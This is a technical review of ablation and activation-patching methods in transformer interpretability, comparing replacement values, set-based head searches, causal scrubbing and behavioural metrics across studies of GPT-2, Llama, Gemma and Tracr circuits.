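The word "backup" suggests a component that is idle until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict:

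contribution of r = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues found that each component's contribution changed roughly linearly with the core's signal. A component that switched on after a failure would instead contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, and then more. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the core in the intact model, and does so less as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91).

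Most of this evidence concerns neurons in a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights had an interpretable connection to words for truth or falsehood. However, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes. The backups as a group were also active in Gong and colleagues' intact model, where they contributed 0.57.

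The two accounts have the same consequence for ranking heads, since B's contribution depends on A in both. But "Head B takes over when head A fails" describes a reaction to damage, while on Ahmad and colleagues' account B does the same thing before and after the knockout.

### Holding downstream heads fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* borrows a remedy from philosophical work on causation. If one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so whether it breaks depends on her throw. The equivalent for a model is to choose some components downstream of the knocked-out heads as "witnesses" and hold them at their values from the original run so that they can't compensate.

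In the invented example, suppose that B writes nothing while A is working. Removing A and holding B at that value lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, so A's effect is now 3.0 instead of 0.4. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found a similar reversal in GPT-2 small:

| Heads | Scored alone | Scored with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

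Their corrupted prompts replaced only the subject's second mention with a third name, so these scores are not comparable with scores from prompts that use three unrelated names.

Researchers seldom know in advance which components to hold fixed. The method therefore averages over many choices of a knocked-out set M and a witness set W:

score = average over M and W of [Y(original run) − Y(M corrupted, W held fixed)]

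where Y is the logit difference. Averaging doesn't remove a basic drawback, which is that a witness may be part of the route by which a head normally acts. The S-Inhibition heads affect the answer largely through the Name Movers. Holding the Name Movers fixed would hide most of what the S-Inhibition heads do, just as holding the backups fixed reveals what the Name Movers do.

### Searching over sets of heads

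GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more, so nobody can test every set. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues built a search method, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the k highest heads as the set to knock out. Optionally, choose some downstream heads at random as witnesses.
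3. Measure the damage and adjust the scores so that more damaging sets become more likely.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. On GPT-2 small, the default sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
5. Rank the heads by the adjustments recorded along the way.

They tested the rankings on GPT-2 small (144 heads), Qwen3-1.7B (448) and Llama-3.1-8B (1,024), using five tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences and tracking which object is in which box. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. Specificity here means the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. Every score is an average over circuit sizes that gives small circuits more weight.

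| Method | Removal | Keep-only | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head knockouts, ranked by harm to the task | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head knockouts, ranked by size of effect in either direction | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, searching over sets of heads did barely better than knocking out one head at a time. Ranking single heads by harm, a much simpler choice, made more difference. It puts heads that oppose the right answer last, and it raised all three scores by 0.07 to 0.09. The top row overstates what tuning can achieve, because Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tried 24 to 76 configurations for each combination and reported the best one's score on the same measure they used to choose it.

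The results behind these averages differed by model. On GPT-2 small, where backup heads are best documented, JuntaLearner and single-head knockouts scored within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every task and measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner did better on all three measures when results were pooled across tasks. It also took only 14 to 16 minutes on that model, compared with 97 for testing every head, but it was two to eight times slower on the two smaller models.

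These results give little support for using witnesses in particular, because the default settings for all three models use none. Holding every eligible downstream head fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. One likely reason is that the final tests don't hold any of the remaining heads fixed. A search with witnesses is meant to find heads that produce the behaviour in the intact model, while a removal test favours heads whose loss the model can't make up for. In the rock example, Suzy broke the bottle, but saving it would require stopping both throwers.

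Searching over sets of heads has better support. According to a statistical model fitted to the runs, starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three scores on all three language models, compared with using sets of one head throughout. The rest of the search method stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of whether sets help than the comparison with ordinary single-head knockouts.

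### Six heads and ten heads in Gemma

The effect of knocking out heads together can change in kind as more heads are included. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They used instructions to induce three modes of agreement, based on warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. For each mode, they zeroed the top six or top ten heads and used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved.

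| Mode | Six heads: sum of single effects | Six heads: joint effect | Ratio | Ten heads: sum of single effects | Ten heads: joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Approval-seeking | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.48 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 1.27 |

In every mode, ablating six heads together has a much smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. With ten heads, the joint effect is close to that sum for warmth and larger than it for the other two modes. Testing only six heads would therefore have led to a different conclusion about how the heads interact. Even ablating ten heads produced only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of ablating a full layer.

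Jain and colleagues interpret the low ratios as a sign that the six heads compensate for one another, but the GPT-2 results suggest the opposite. When heads back each other up, removing one does little damage and removing them together does a lot, so their ratio should be above 1. For warmth and approval-seeking, removing all six heads did about as much damage as removing a single head did on average, which is closer to the pattern for a chain or an AND arrangement.

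The use of KL divergence could also explain the result. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits and is never negative. If two heads push the logits equally far in the same direction, the joint effect is twice the sum of the single effects, even though their contributions add up linearly. If they push equally far in opposite directions, the joint effect is zero. A ratio below 1 may therefore mean only that the heads' contributions partly cancel. The logit difference avoids this problem because it has a sign and, apart from the final rescaling, adds up direct contributions to the logits.

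### What a null result leaves open

If removing a head does not change the model's output, the model does not need that head on those prompts when all the other heads can respond to its removal. The head may still help produce the behaviour in the intact model, or it may matter only after another head has been removed. Gong and colleagues prove that the second possibility can be undetectable from the intact model. They construct a case in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activity, small changes to either have the same effect on the output, and removing either one alone has no effect. No score based on these quantities can distinguish the two components, however many prompts are tested.

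Gong and colleagues' method ranks heads by how much each head's effect grows after a known set of heads is removed. With GPT-2 small's three Name Movers removed, it ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single knockouts. But the method depends on removing the right heads first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three, matched for depth and for how much damage their removal did, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Across 12 tests that covered other groups of heads and another task, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to repair.

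*Slaying the Hydra* does not require a known set of primary heads, but its rankings depend on which sets the search samples. Suppose the invented example also has a head C that always contributes 1.0, and that when the search tests A or B, it has also removed that head's partner with probability p. A's average effect is then 0.4 + 2.6p and B's is 2.6p, so C ranks above both when p is small and below both when p is large.

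| Chance that the partner is also removed | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single knockouts) | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.00 | A, C, B |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 1.00 | A, B, C |

All three rankings are correct averages for the same model, and measuring more prompts would not make them agree. In JuntaLearner, the set sizes, the share of witnesses and the choice between noising and denoising have the same role as p. For example, starting with larger sets improved the removal and specificity scores but slightly lowered the keep-only score, because large sets favour heads that matter in combination.

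Searching over sets can therefore find backups that single knockouts miss, but the results still depend on selection, now through the rule for sampling sets. Researchers can at least state that rule and vary it. A head that ranks near the top across many set sizes is a safer candidate for a circuit than one that does so at only one size.

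## What replaces a removed head, and what exactly is cut

Two researchers can remove the same set of heads and still get different results, because a head's output has to be replaced with something. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output on a prompt x into two parts:

r(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on a prompt x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. Resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′) from another prompt x′.

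### What each replacement leaves behind

Removing a head's mean output, μ, can do damage unrelated to the task. Suppose a head writes 9 on some prompts and 11 on others, and a later component stops working if its input falls below 5. Replacing the head's output with the mean, 10, removes the difference between the prompts but keeps the later component working. Replacing it with 0 stops the later component from working, even if the model never uses the difference between 9 and 11.

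Mean ablation avoids this problem but keeps any information shared across the reference set. The mean can also be a value that the head never produces. If a head outputs +2 and −2 equally often, its mean is 0. A later neuron that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones would then output 0. With resampling, the same neuron would output 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 1. Mean and resample ablation can therefore give different results even with the same reference prompts.

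Resampling uses values that the head does produce, but those values carry information about another prompt. If x′ is the sentence about Mary and John with the two names swapped, a Name Mover's replacement output raises the logit of "John". The logit difference then falls both because the head no longer raises the logit of the right answer and because it now raises the logit of the wrong one.

### An average that kept the signal

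The problem with means affected early versions of the work that discovered the indirect-object circuit. Those versions replaced each head's output with its average over the task's own sentences. Knocking out the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which detect the repeated name, then seemed to have little effect.

The knockout left the heads' main contribution in place because the average still contained the fact that a name was repeated, though not which name. These heads write at the subject's second mention, where that fact is probably enough to mark the name as the one to avoid.

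In the published version, Wang and colleagues switched to sentences with three unrelated names and computed a separate average for each template. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another, so averaging over all templates would have blurred grammatical information they wanted to preserve.

This error made important heads look unimportant. In a keep-only test, it would make the circuit look better than it is, because the heads outside the circuit would still supply part of the answer.

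### Six choices in a knockout

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in the design of a knockout:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| What to cut | A component, one connection between two components, or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled value or random noise |
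| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or restore parts of a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, including those that introduced the indirect-object, docstring and greater-than circuits, and found that no two had made the same six choices. (All this assumes that the code cuts what the researcher intends, unlike the misplaced zeroing that Huang found.)

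Researchers can knock out a whole component or cut a single connection between components. Each head connects to every later component through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer feeds 132 later heads, 12 MLPs and the output. Knocking out that head changes what all of them receive, while cutting one connection changes what only one of them receives. Cutting a path is more specific still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can rarely test them all.

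Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections, but they tested it by knocking out heads. This test keeps every connection between two circuit heads, including those their circuit omits, such as the direct ones from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers. The 87% faithfulness score therefore measures a larger circuit than the one they described.

### Three circuits re-tested

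Miller and colleagues repeated the keep-only test on the indirect-object circuit and varied one choice at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of heads | Rises to a median of about 150% |
| Resample instead of using means | Falls when cutting heads (p = 0.00001), with no significant change when cutting connections |
| Ignore token positions | Falls |
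| Average over more reference prompts | Rises steadily |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |

The first row is the most serious problem for the original account because it tests the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. A score of 150% means that the circuit alone gives the right name a much larger lead than the full model does. The connections left out of the circuit must, on balance, reduce that lead.

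The effect of the reference prompts is easier to explain. The original averages used only about seven prompts per template, so they still contained traces of particular names, which can push the model towards a wrong answer. Averaging over more prompts removes these traces.

The last row is partly an artefact of division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of the averages is 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%, but the percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Some of the real prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model was nearly undecided on them. Such outliers can't account for all the variation, because scores differed by up to 50 percentage points even among the middle half of prompts. An average near 100% therefore does not mean that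 the circuit matches the model on a typical prompt.

In its original test, which cut heads and resampled their outputs, the docstring circuit completed 58% of prompts correctly, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead, resampling gave a lower score than the original test, and replacing activations with their means gave a higher one. Restricting the circuit to the token positions its discoverers had specified also lowered the score considerably, which suggests that its heads matter at other positions too. Restricting positions had raised the score of the indirect-object circuit.

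The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with means, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampled values instead, it was 0%. The resampled values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a specific wrong answer. The circuit on its own also scored 0% with resampling, but did far better with means.

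That 0% doesn't refute the original claim, which was only about where in the model the recall takes place. Removing the circuit destroyed the model's performance whichever replacement was used, as expected if the location is right. A researcher who saw just the keep-only test with resampling might have discarded a correct finding.

### When the right circuit depends on the replacement

These circuits may be wrong, which could explain their unstable scores. Miller and colleagues therefore tested two Tracr models, whose programs are known exactly. In the model that calculates the proportion of x's, an attention head receives each token's position from the input, and these positions are the same for every prompt of a given length.

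Zeroing this connection destroys the position information and makes the program fail, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy and changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though the program is the same.

This had already distorted an evaluation of automated search methods. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits for the two programs by zero ablation, then scored three search methods that relied on resampling, none of which fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work with connections rather than whole components. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

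### Causal scrubbing of the indirect-object circuit

Knockouts test which components a circuit needs but not what those components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher states what each part of the circuit is supposed to compute, then replaces that part's activity with its activity on another prompt where the computation should give the same result. If a head only detects whether a number is even, for example, its output for 4 should work just as well when the input is 10. Parts outside the circuit get activity from arbitrary prompts. The method treats each path through the model separately, so the same head can receive different replacements on different paths. If the explanation is right, these replacements should not affect performance.

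One of the indirect-object circuit's discoverers later ran two versions of this test, with results given here as averages and standard deviations across prompts:

| What the test left intact | Logit difference | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's heads and connections, with every MLP along them | 1.85 ± 2.13 | 50% ± 57 |
| The same heads, with only a few specified routes through MLPs | 0.83 ± 2.13 | 22% ± 64 |

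The first version is the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues made no claims about the MLPs. It still preserved only half of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original test. The spread is as important as the average, because if the values roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name the higher logit on about one prompt in five in the first version and one in three in the second.

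The same circuit has therefore scored 87%, about 150% and 50%. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since both tests restricted the circuit to its stated connections. The summary statistics may explain some of the gap, because the 150% is a median of per-prompt percentages and the 50% comes from an average logit difference. Treating paths separately may also contribute, because it prevents the circuit from relying on any consistency between them. Neither test establishes how much of the model's behaviour the circuit accounts for, but the low scrubbing score weakens the claim that its heads and connections are nearly sufficient.

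Few circuits have been tested as strictly as causal scrubbing requires. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, validated its circuits with mean ablation. Causal scrubbing would require the model to perform well when an irrelevant component is set to any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, and this proved much harder to satisfy in early experiments. In those experiments, patching in values from another prompt made good scores easy to reach but gave unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave much more complete ones. Resampling is therefore not always harsher than mean ablation. If the second prompt is nearly identical to the first, the patched values keep almost everything the model needs.

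### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to remove the arbitrariness. They say a replacement can harm performance through deletion, which removes information about the prompt, or spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or produces a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relies on the component, so a good ablation should minimize spoofing.

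Their solution is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)) over prompts X from the task

M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train the models.

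They call this choice canonical, in a certain sense, because it measures how well the model could have done on the task without this component. Optimal ablation never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. This is because any replacement that contains no information about the current prompt amounts to drawing a value at random, independently of the prompt. Its average harm is the average of the harm those values do as constants, which can't be lower than the harm done by a*, the least harmful constant.

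In practice, optimal ablation does far less damage than the older methods. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from using the mean. They argue that most of the damage measured with the older methods comes from spoofing.

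The ranking of components also changed with the replacement. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by a carefully matched replacement, taken from the same sentence with three unrelated names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for means and 0.590 for zeros. Gong and colleagues found a similar weakness in zeroing. When they knocked out single heads, a documented backup ranked above another head 60% of the time with zeros and 75% with means.

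Optimal ablation is also kinder to circuits in keep-only tests. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, the best circuit's error was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. It also changed the verdict on the circuits that researchers had traced by hand:

| | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the hand-traced circuit, optimal ablation | 29% | 42% |
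| Improvement over the hand-traced circuit, other ablations | 84–85% | 70–84% |

The figures show how much an automated search could reduce the error using no more connections than the hand-traced circuit. Under optimal ablation, the hand-traced circuits are fairly close to the best available. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since those circuits came from a detailed study of the model. But that argument assumes the circuits are right, so it can't also be independent evidence that they are.

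Optimal ablation is also limited because the constant a* can contain anything that is true of all the task's prompts. It can't identify the repeated name on a given prompt, but it can include the fact that some name is repeated. One candidate for a* is the average over the task's own sentences, which misled the early work on this circuit. Optimal ablation does no more damage than that average, so it would probably make the repetition detectors look unimportant again.

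Li and Janson would reply that a fact shared by every prompt isn't information about any particular prompt. That is correct under their definition, but it also means optimal ablation is canonical only once someone has chosen the set of prompts. A researcher who wants to explain how the model detects repetition would count some of the damage Li and Janson attribute to spoofing as deletion.

### Where zero and mean ablation disagree

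Several recent studies allow a direct comparison of replacements, and the results are mixed. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms are Transferable*, looked for heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text and related languages. (The same zero-ablation results for the one-billion-parameter model appeared earlier, under the title *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*.) They used mean ablation to prune their circuits, then repeated the tests with zeros. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the two tests favoured different heads:

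| Heads | Accuracy retained, keep-only | Accuracy lost, removal |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 63.95% | 16.04% |
| Heads with relevance scores nearest zero | 69.90% | 5.59% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 52.00% | −1.80% |

Heads chosen for their irrelevance outperformed the circuit when everything else was set to zero. In Buginese, one of the five languages, these heads retained 93.35% of the model's accuracy, while the circuit retained 59.45%. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that zeroing may have removed heads that interfere with the task, or that other heads duplicate the circuit's function.

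A simpler explanation is that the keep-only scores are close to chance. The task has three labels, so a model that always gives the same label is right a third of the time on a balanced set of examples. If the intact model were right 60% of the time, a score of one third would count as retaining about 56% of its accuracy. The removal test doesn't have this problem, and the circuit came out ahead on it in both Llama models.

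Replacement methods can also disagree about a single head. A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B measured a feature, a pattern of activity that responds to the second occurrence of a word. Zeroing one head in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing that head's output with its mean increased the activity by 7%. Zeroing therefore suggests a circuit in which one head drives one feature, while mean replacement suggests there is no such circuit.

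Zero lies outside anything the head produced in training, but the mean may also be misleading here. The experimenter averaged over the same prompts used for the test, all of which ended in a repeated token, so the average may have preserved the signal the feature responds to, as it did in the early indirect-object work. An average over prompts without repetition would help decide between the two readings. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

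*Thinking Sparks!* reports a milder conflict. In preliminary tests with mean ablation, removing either the heads associated with reasoning or a comparison set from the base model lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. The study uses zero ablation instead, on the grounds that it is testing whether performance depends on the heads' entire output.

Other removal tests give nearly the same answer with either replacement:

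- In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%.
- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Knocking out the heads responsible made the model revert to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the prompt. The means came from ordinary sums, so they contained no trace of the extra one.
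- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) removed circuits for six tasks from five models. Across 180 combinations, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

The last result is the broadest but is less reassuring than it looks. With one of the study's two methods for selecting circuits, removing a task's own circuit did only about one percentage point more damage than removing another task's circuit, so the results with both replacements may reflect general damage to the model. In the two Gemma models, these circuits also consisted almost entirely of MLPs.

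In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often the symbols B and C appeared in a prompt and measured how this shifted a model's preference between two answer words. They then selected small sets of heads that carried the shift, for four ways of ordering the symbols, and tested each set with eight replacements. Removing the heads reduced the shift under every replacement, by at least 81%, 52%, 80% and 71% for the four orderings. All four figures are below the 85% that Li and colleagues had set as their standard for strong removal.

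Together, these studies suggest that a large effect in a removal test usually persists when the replacement changes, although its size may differ. Keep-only scores are more sensitive to the choice of replacement because a keep-only test replaces hundreds of heads, while a removal test may replace five. Each replacement can preserve something the circuit should have supplied or disrupt something it needs.

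### Whether each ablation answers its own question

Defenders of knockouts can reply that conflicting scores are compatible because each ablation correctly tests a different question. Miller and colleagues largely accept this, because the indirect-object circuit has to work out that a name comes next under zero ablation, but not when the replacements are means over sentences that call for a name, which already carry that information. A mean over ordinary web text would also remove most of the expectation of a name, so the choice of text to average over matters more here than the choice between a zero and a mean.

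The reply works well for the Tracr example, where the only dispute is whether finding a token's position is part of the task. It works less well when two replacements are meant to remove the same information. When Miller and colleagues cut heads, they got significantly different scores from means and resampled values, even though both came from the same unrelated-name sentences and were meant to remove the identity and repetition of the names. Both replacements tested the same question, and the scores differed because the substituted values affected the rest of the model differently.

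Some choices in designing a knockout do not depend on the question being asked. Miller and colleagues hold that if a circuit consists of particular connections at particular positions, the test should cut connections at those positions. By that standard, the original tests of the indirect-object and docstring circuits tested something other than the circuits as originally described.

It also matters whether researchers fix the question before choosing a replacement, because the question can then guide the choice. If they instead try several replacements and keep the one that best separates the selected heads from the others, they can always find a question afterwards that the result answers.

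To test the claim that certain heads detect a repeated name, the replacement must not contain the repetition signal. This rules out averages over the task's own sentences and constants fitted to them. The replacement can instead be zero, or an average or a resampled value from sentences with unrelated names. If the heads matter under only one of these replacements, the effect may come from the replacement rather than the loss of the signal.

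## How the measure of behaviour changes the verdict

After choosing the heads and the replacement, researchers still have to turn the model's output into a number. GPT-2 small's output is a score for each of about 50,000 tokens, and most measures use only one or two of these scores. The same knockout can therefore make a head look essential by one measure and irrelevant by another.

### What each measure misses

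Five measures are common. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. Probability and log-probability describe how likely the model considers the right answer. The logit difference compares the right answer with one wrong answer. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before a knockout (p) and after it (q):

KL = Σ p(token) · ln[p(token) / q(token)]

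It is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if the knockout makes tokens that the intact model considered likely very unlikely.

In an invented example, a model has a four-word vocabulary. After "John gave a drink to", its logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John", 3 for "the" and 1 for "a". One head raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John", a second raises both names' logits equally, and a third raises the logit for "the" relative to "a".

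| Head removed | New logits (Mary, John, the, a) | Top word | Probability of "Mary" | Log-probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2, 3, 1 | Mary | 83% | −0.19 | 3 | 0 |
| Favours Mary over John | 4, 3, 3, 1 | Mary | 56% | −0.58 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Raises both names | 2, −1, 3, 1 | the | 24% | −1.42 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Favours "the" over "a" | 5, 2, 1, 3 | Mary | 83% | −0.19 | 3 | 0.19 |

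Knocking out the head that chooses between the names doesn't change accuracy, because "Mary" is still the top prediction. The logit difference between the names doesn't detect the head that raises both of them, which matters only if the question is why the model predicts a name at all. KL divergence detects all three heads, but its value is nearly the same for the head that chooses between the names as for the one that chooses between "the" and "a".

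Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe further problems in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. When many heads each contribute a little, measuring accuracy makes the one that tips the answer look solely responsible. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes near 0% or 100%, as in Huang's study of copying heads. Changes in probability depend heavily on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Log-probability levels off once the model is nearly certain.

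Researchers trust the logit difference most, but it can make a head seem important when it isn't if they restore that head in a corrupted run. The model starts out favouring the wrong answer in such a run, so a change that merely disrupts the model pushes the two logits closer together, which looks like a partial recovery. Checking each logit separately exposes this error.

Probability can miss heads that oppose the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored single heads in GPT-2 small after changing the subject's second mention to the other name. The original answer then had a probability of only 3%, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here required a drop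 of about 2.7 points. Restoring the Negative Name Mover L11H10 caused a drop of 2.2 points, so it went undetected. When they used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.05%, and both Negative Name Movers went undetected, although the logit difference revealed them.

The choice of measure can also change where a computation appears to happen. An influential 2022 study concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact about a subject, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, mainly in MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at different tokens and compared the total effect at that last token with the total at the middle tokens of the name. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

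The measures of behaviour have not all agreed in tests of well-known circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of measure to matter less when researchers test a finished circuit, because all the measures should then agree.

### Matching on average

A circuit can match a model's average logit difference without matching the model on any prompt. Here are four invented prompts, where a positive number means a preference for the right name:

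| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | −1 | 7 | −8 | 8 |
| 4 | −3 | 5 | −8 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

On all four prompts, the circuit and the model choose different names. The circuit's faithfulness score is still 100%, because its errors cancel out when averaged. Comparing accuracies would not reveal the mismatch either, since the model and the circuit are each right on two of the four prompts. The mean absolute difference reveals it because it averages the size of each error, regardless of sign.

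Wang and colleagues scored the indirect-object circuit by the difference between its average performance and the full model's. The circuit does noticeably worse when the absolute difference is taken on each prompt and then averaged, an issue one of the paper's reviewers raised.

Chan and colleagues defended averaging over prompts when they introduced causal scrubbing. They argued that if noise partly drives a model's output, an explanation that matched the output on every prompt would have to explain the noise too. For example, a network with random weights gives different outputs on different prompts, although it does nothing interesting that needs an explanation.

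A trained model produces the same logits each time it runs on the same prompt, so "noise" here means influences that have nothing to do with the behaviour and average out across prompts. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to explain how a model usually succeeds and the circuit's deviations follow no pattern. It fails if the aim is to understand the model's mistakes, or if the deviations depend on some feature of the prompt. For example, if Mary came first in prompts 1 and 2, and John in prompts 3 and 4, the circuit would be missing an effect of word order. Nainani and colleagues found an effect of this kind in GPT-2 small.

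### When 94% recovered is a large loss

Percentages can also make a circuit look closer to the model than it is. Suppose that guessing at random gives a loss of 10 nats per token, the full model has a loss of 2.1, and a circuit has a loss of 2.6. The share recovered is

(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9 ≈ 94%

Most of those 7.9 nats are easy to gain. A predictor that used only the frequency of each word might reach 7 nats, which would count as recovering 38%. The last half-nat is much harder to gain, since a loss of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundredth or even a thousandth of the size. If the behaviour under study appears only in the larger model, matching the smaller model's loss is little evidence that a circuit explains the behaviour.

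The percentage is high because the baseline is random guessing. If researchers measured progress from the small model's 2.6 nats instead, the same circuit would recover 0%. They could avoid this problem by reporting the loss itself, along with the size of an ordinary model that has the same loss.

The indirect-object circuit's 87% has a milder version of the same problem. The full model's average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one, and the circuit's 3.10 to about 22 to 1.

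### The worst prompts

A circuit can have a low average error and still fail completely on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts for the indirect-object, docstring and greater-than circuits. They ran keep-only tests with resample ablation, cutting connections rather than heads. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 task prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all million pairs.

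The original studies had used replacement prompts that resembled the task prompt more closely. In the indirect-object task, for example, the two prompts shared a place and an object. The table gives results for both the free and the matched pairings:

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
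| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

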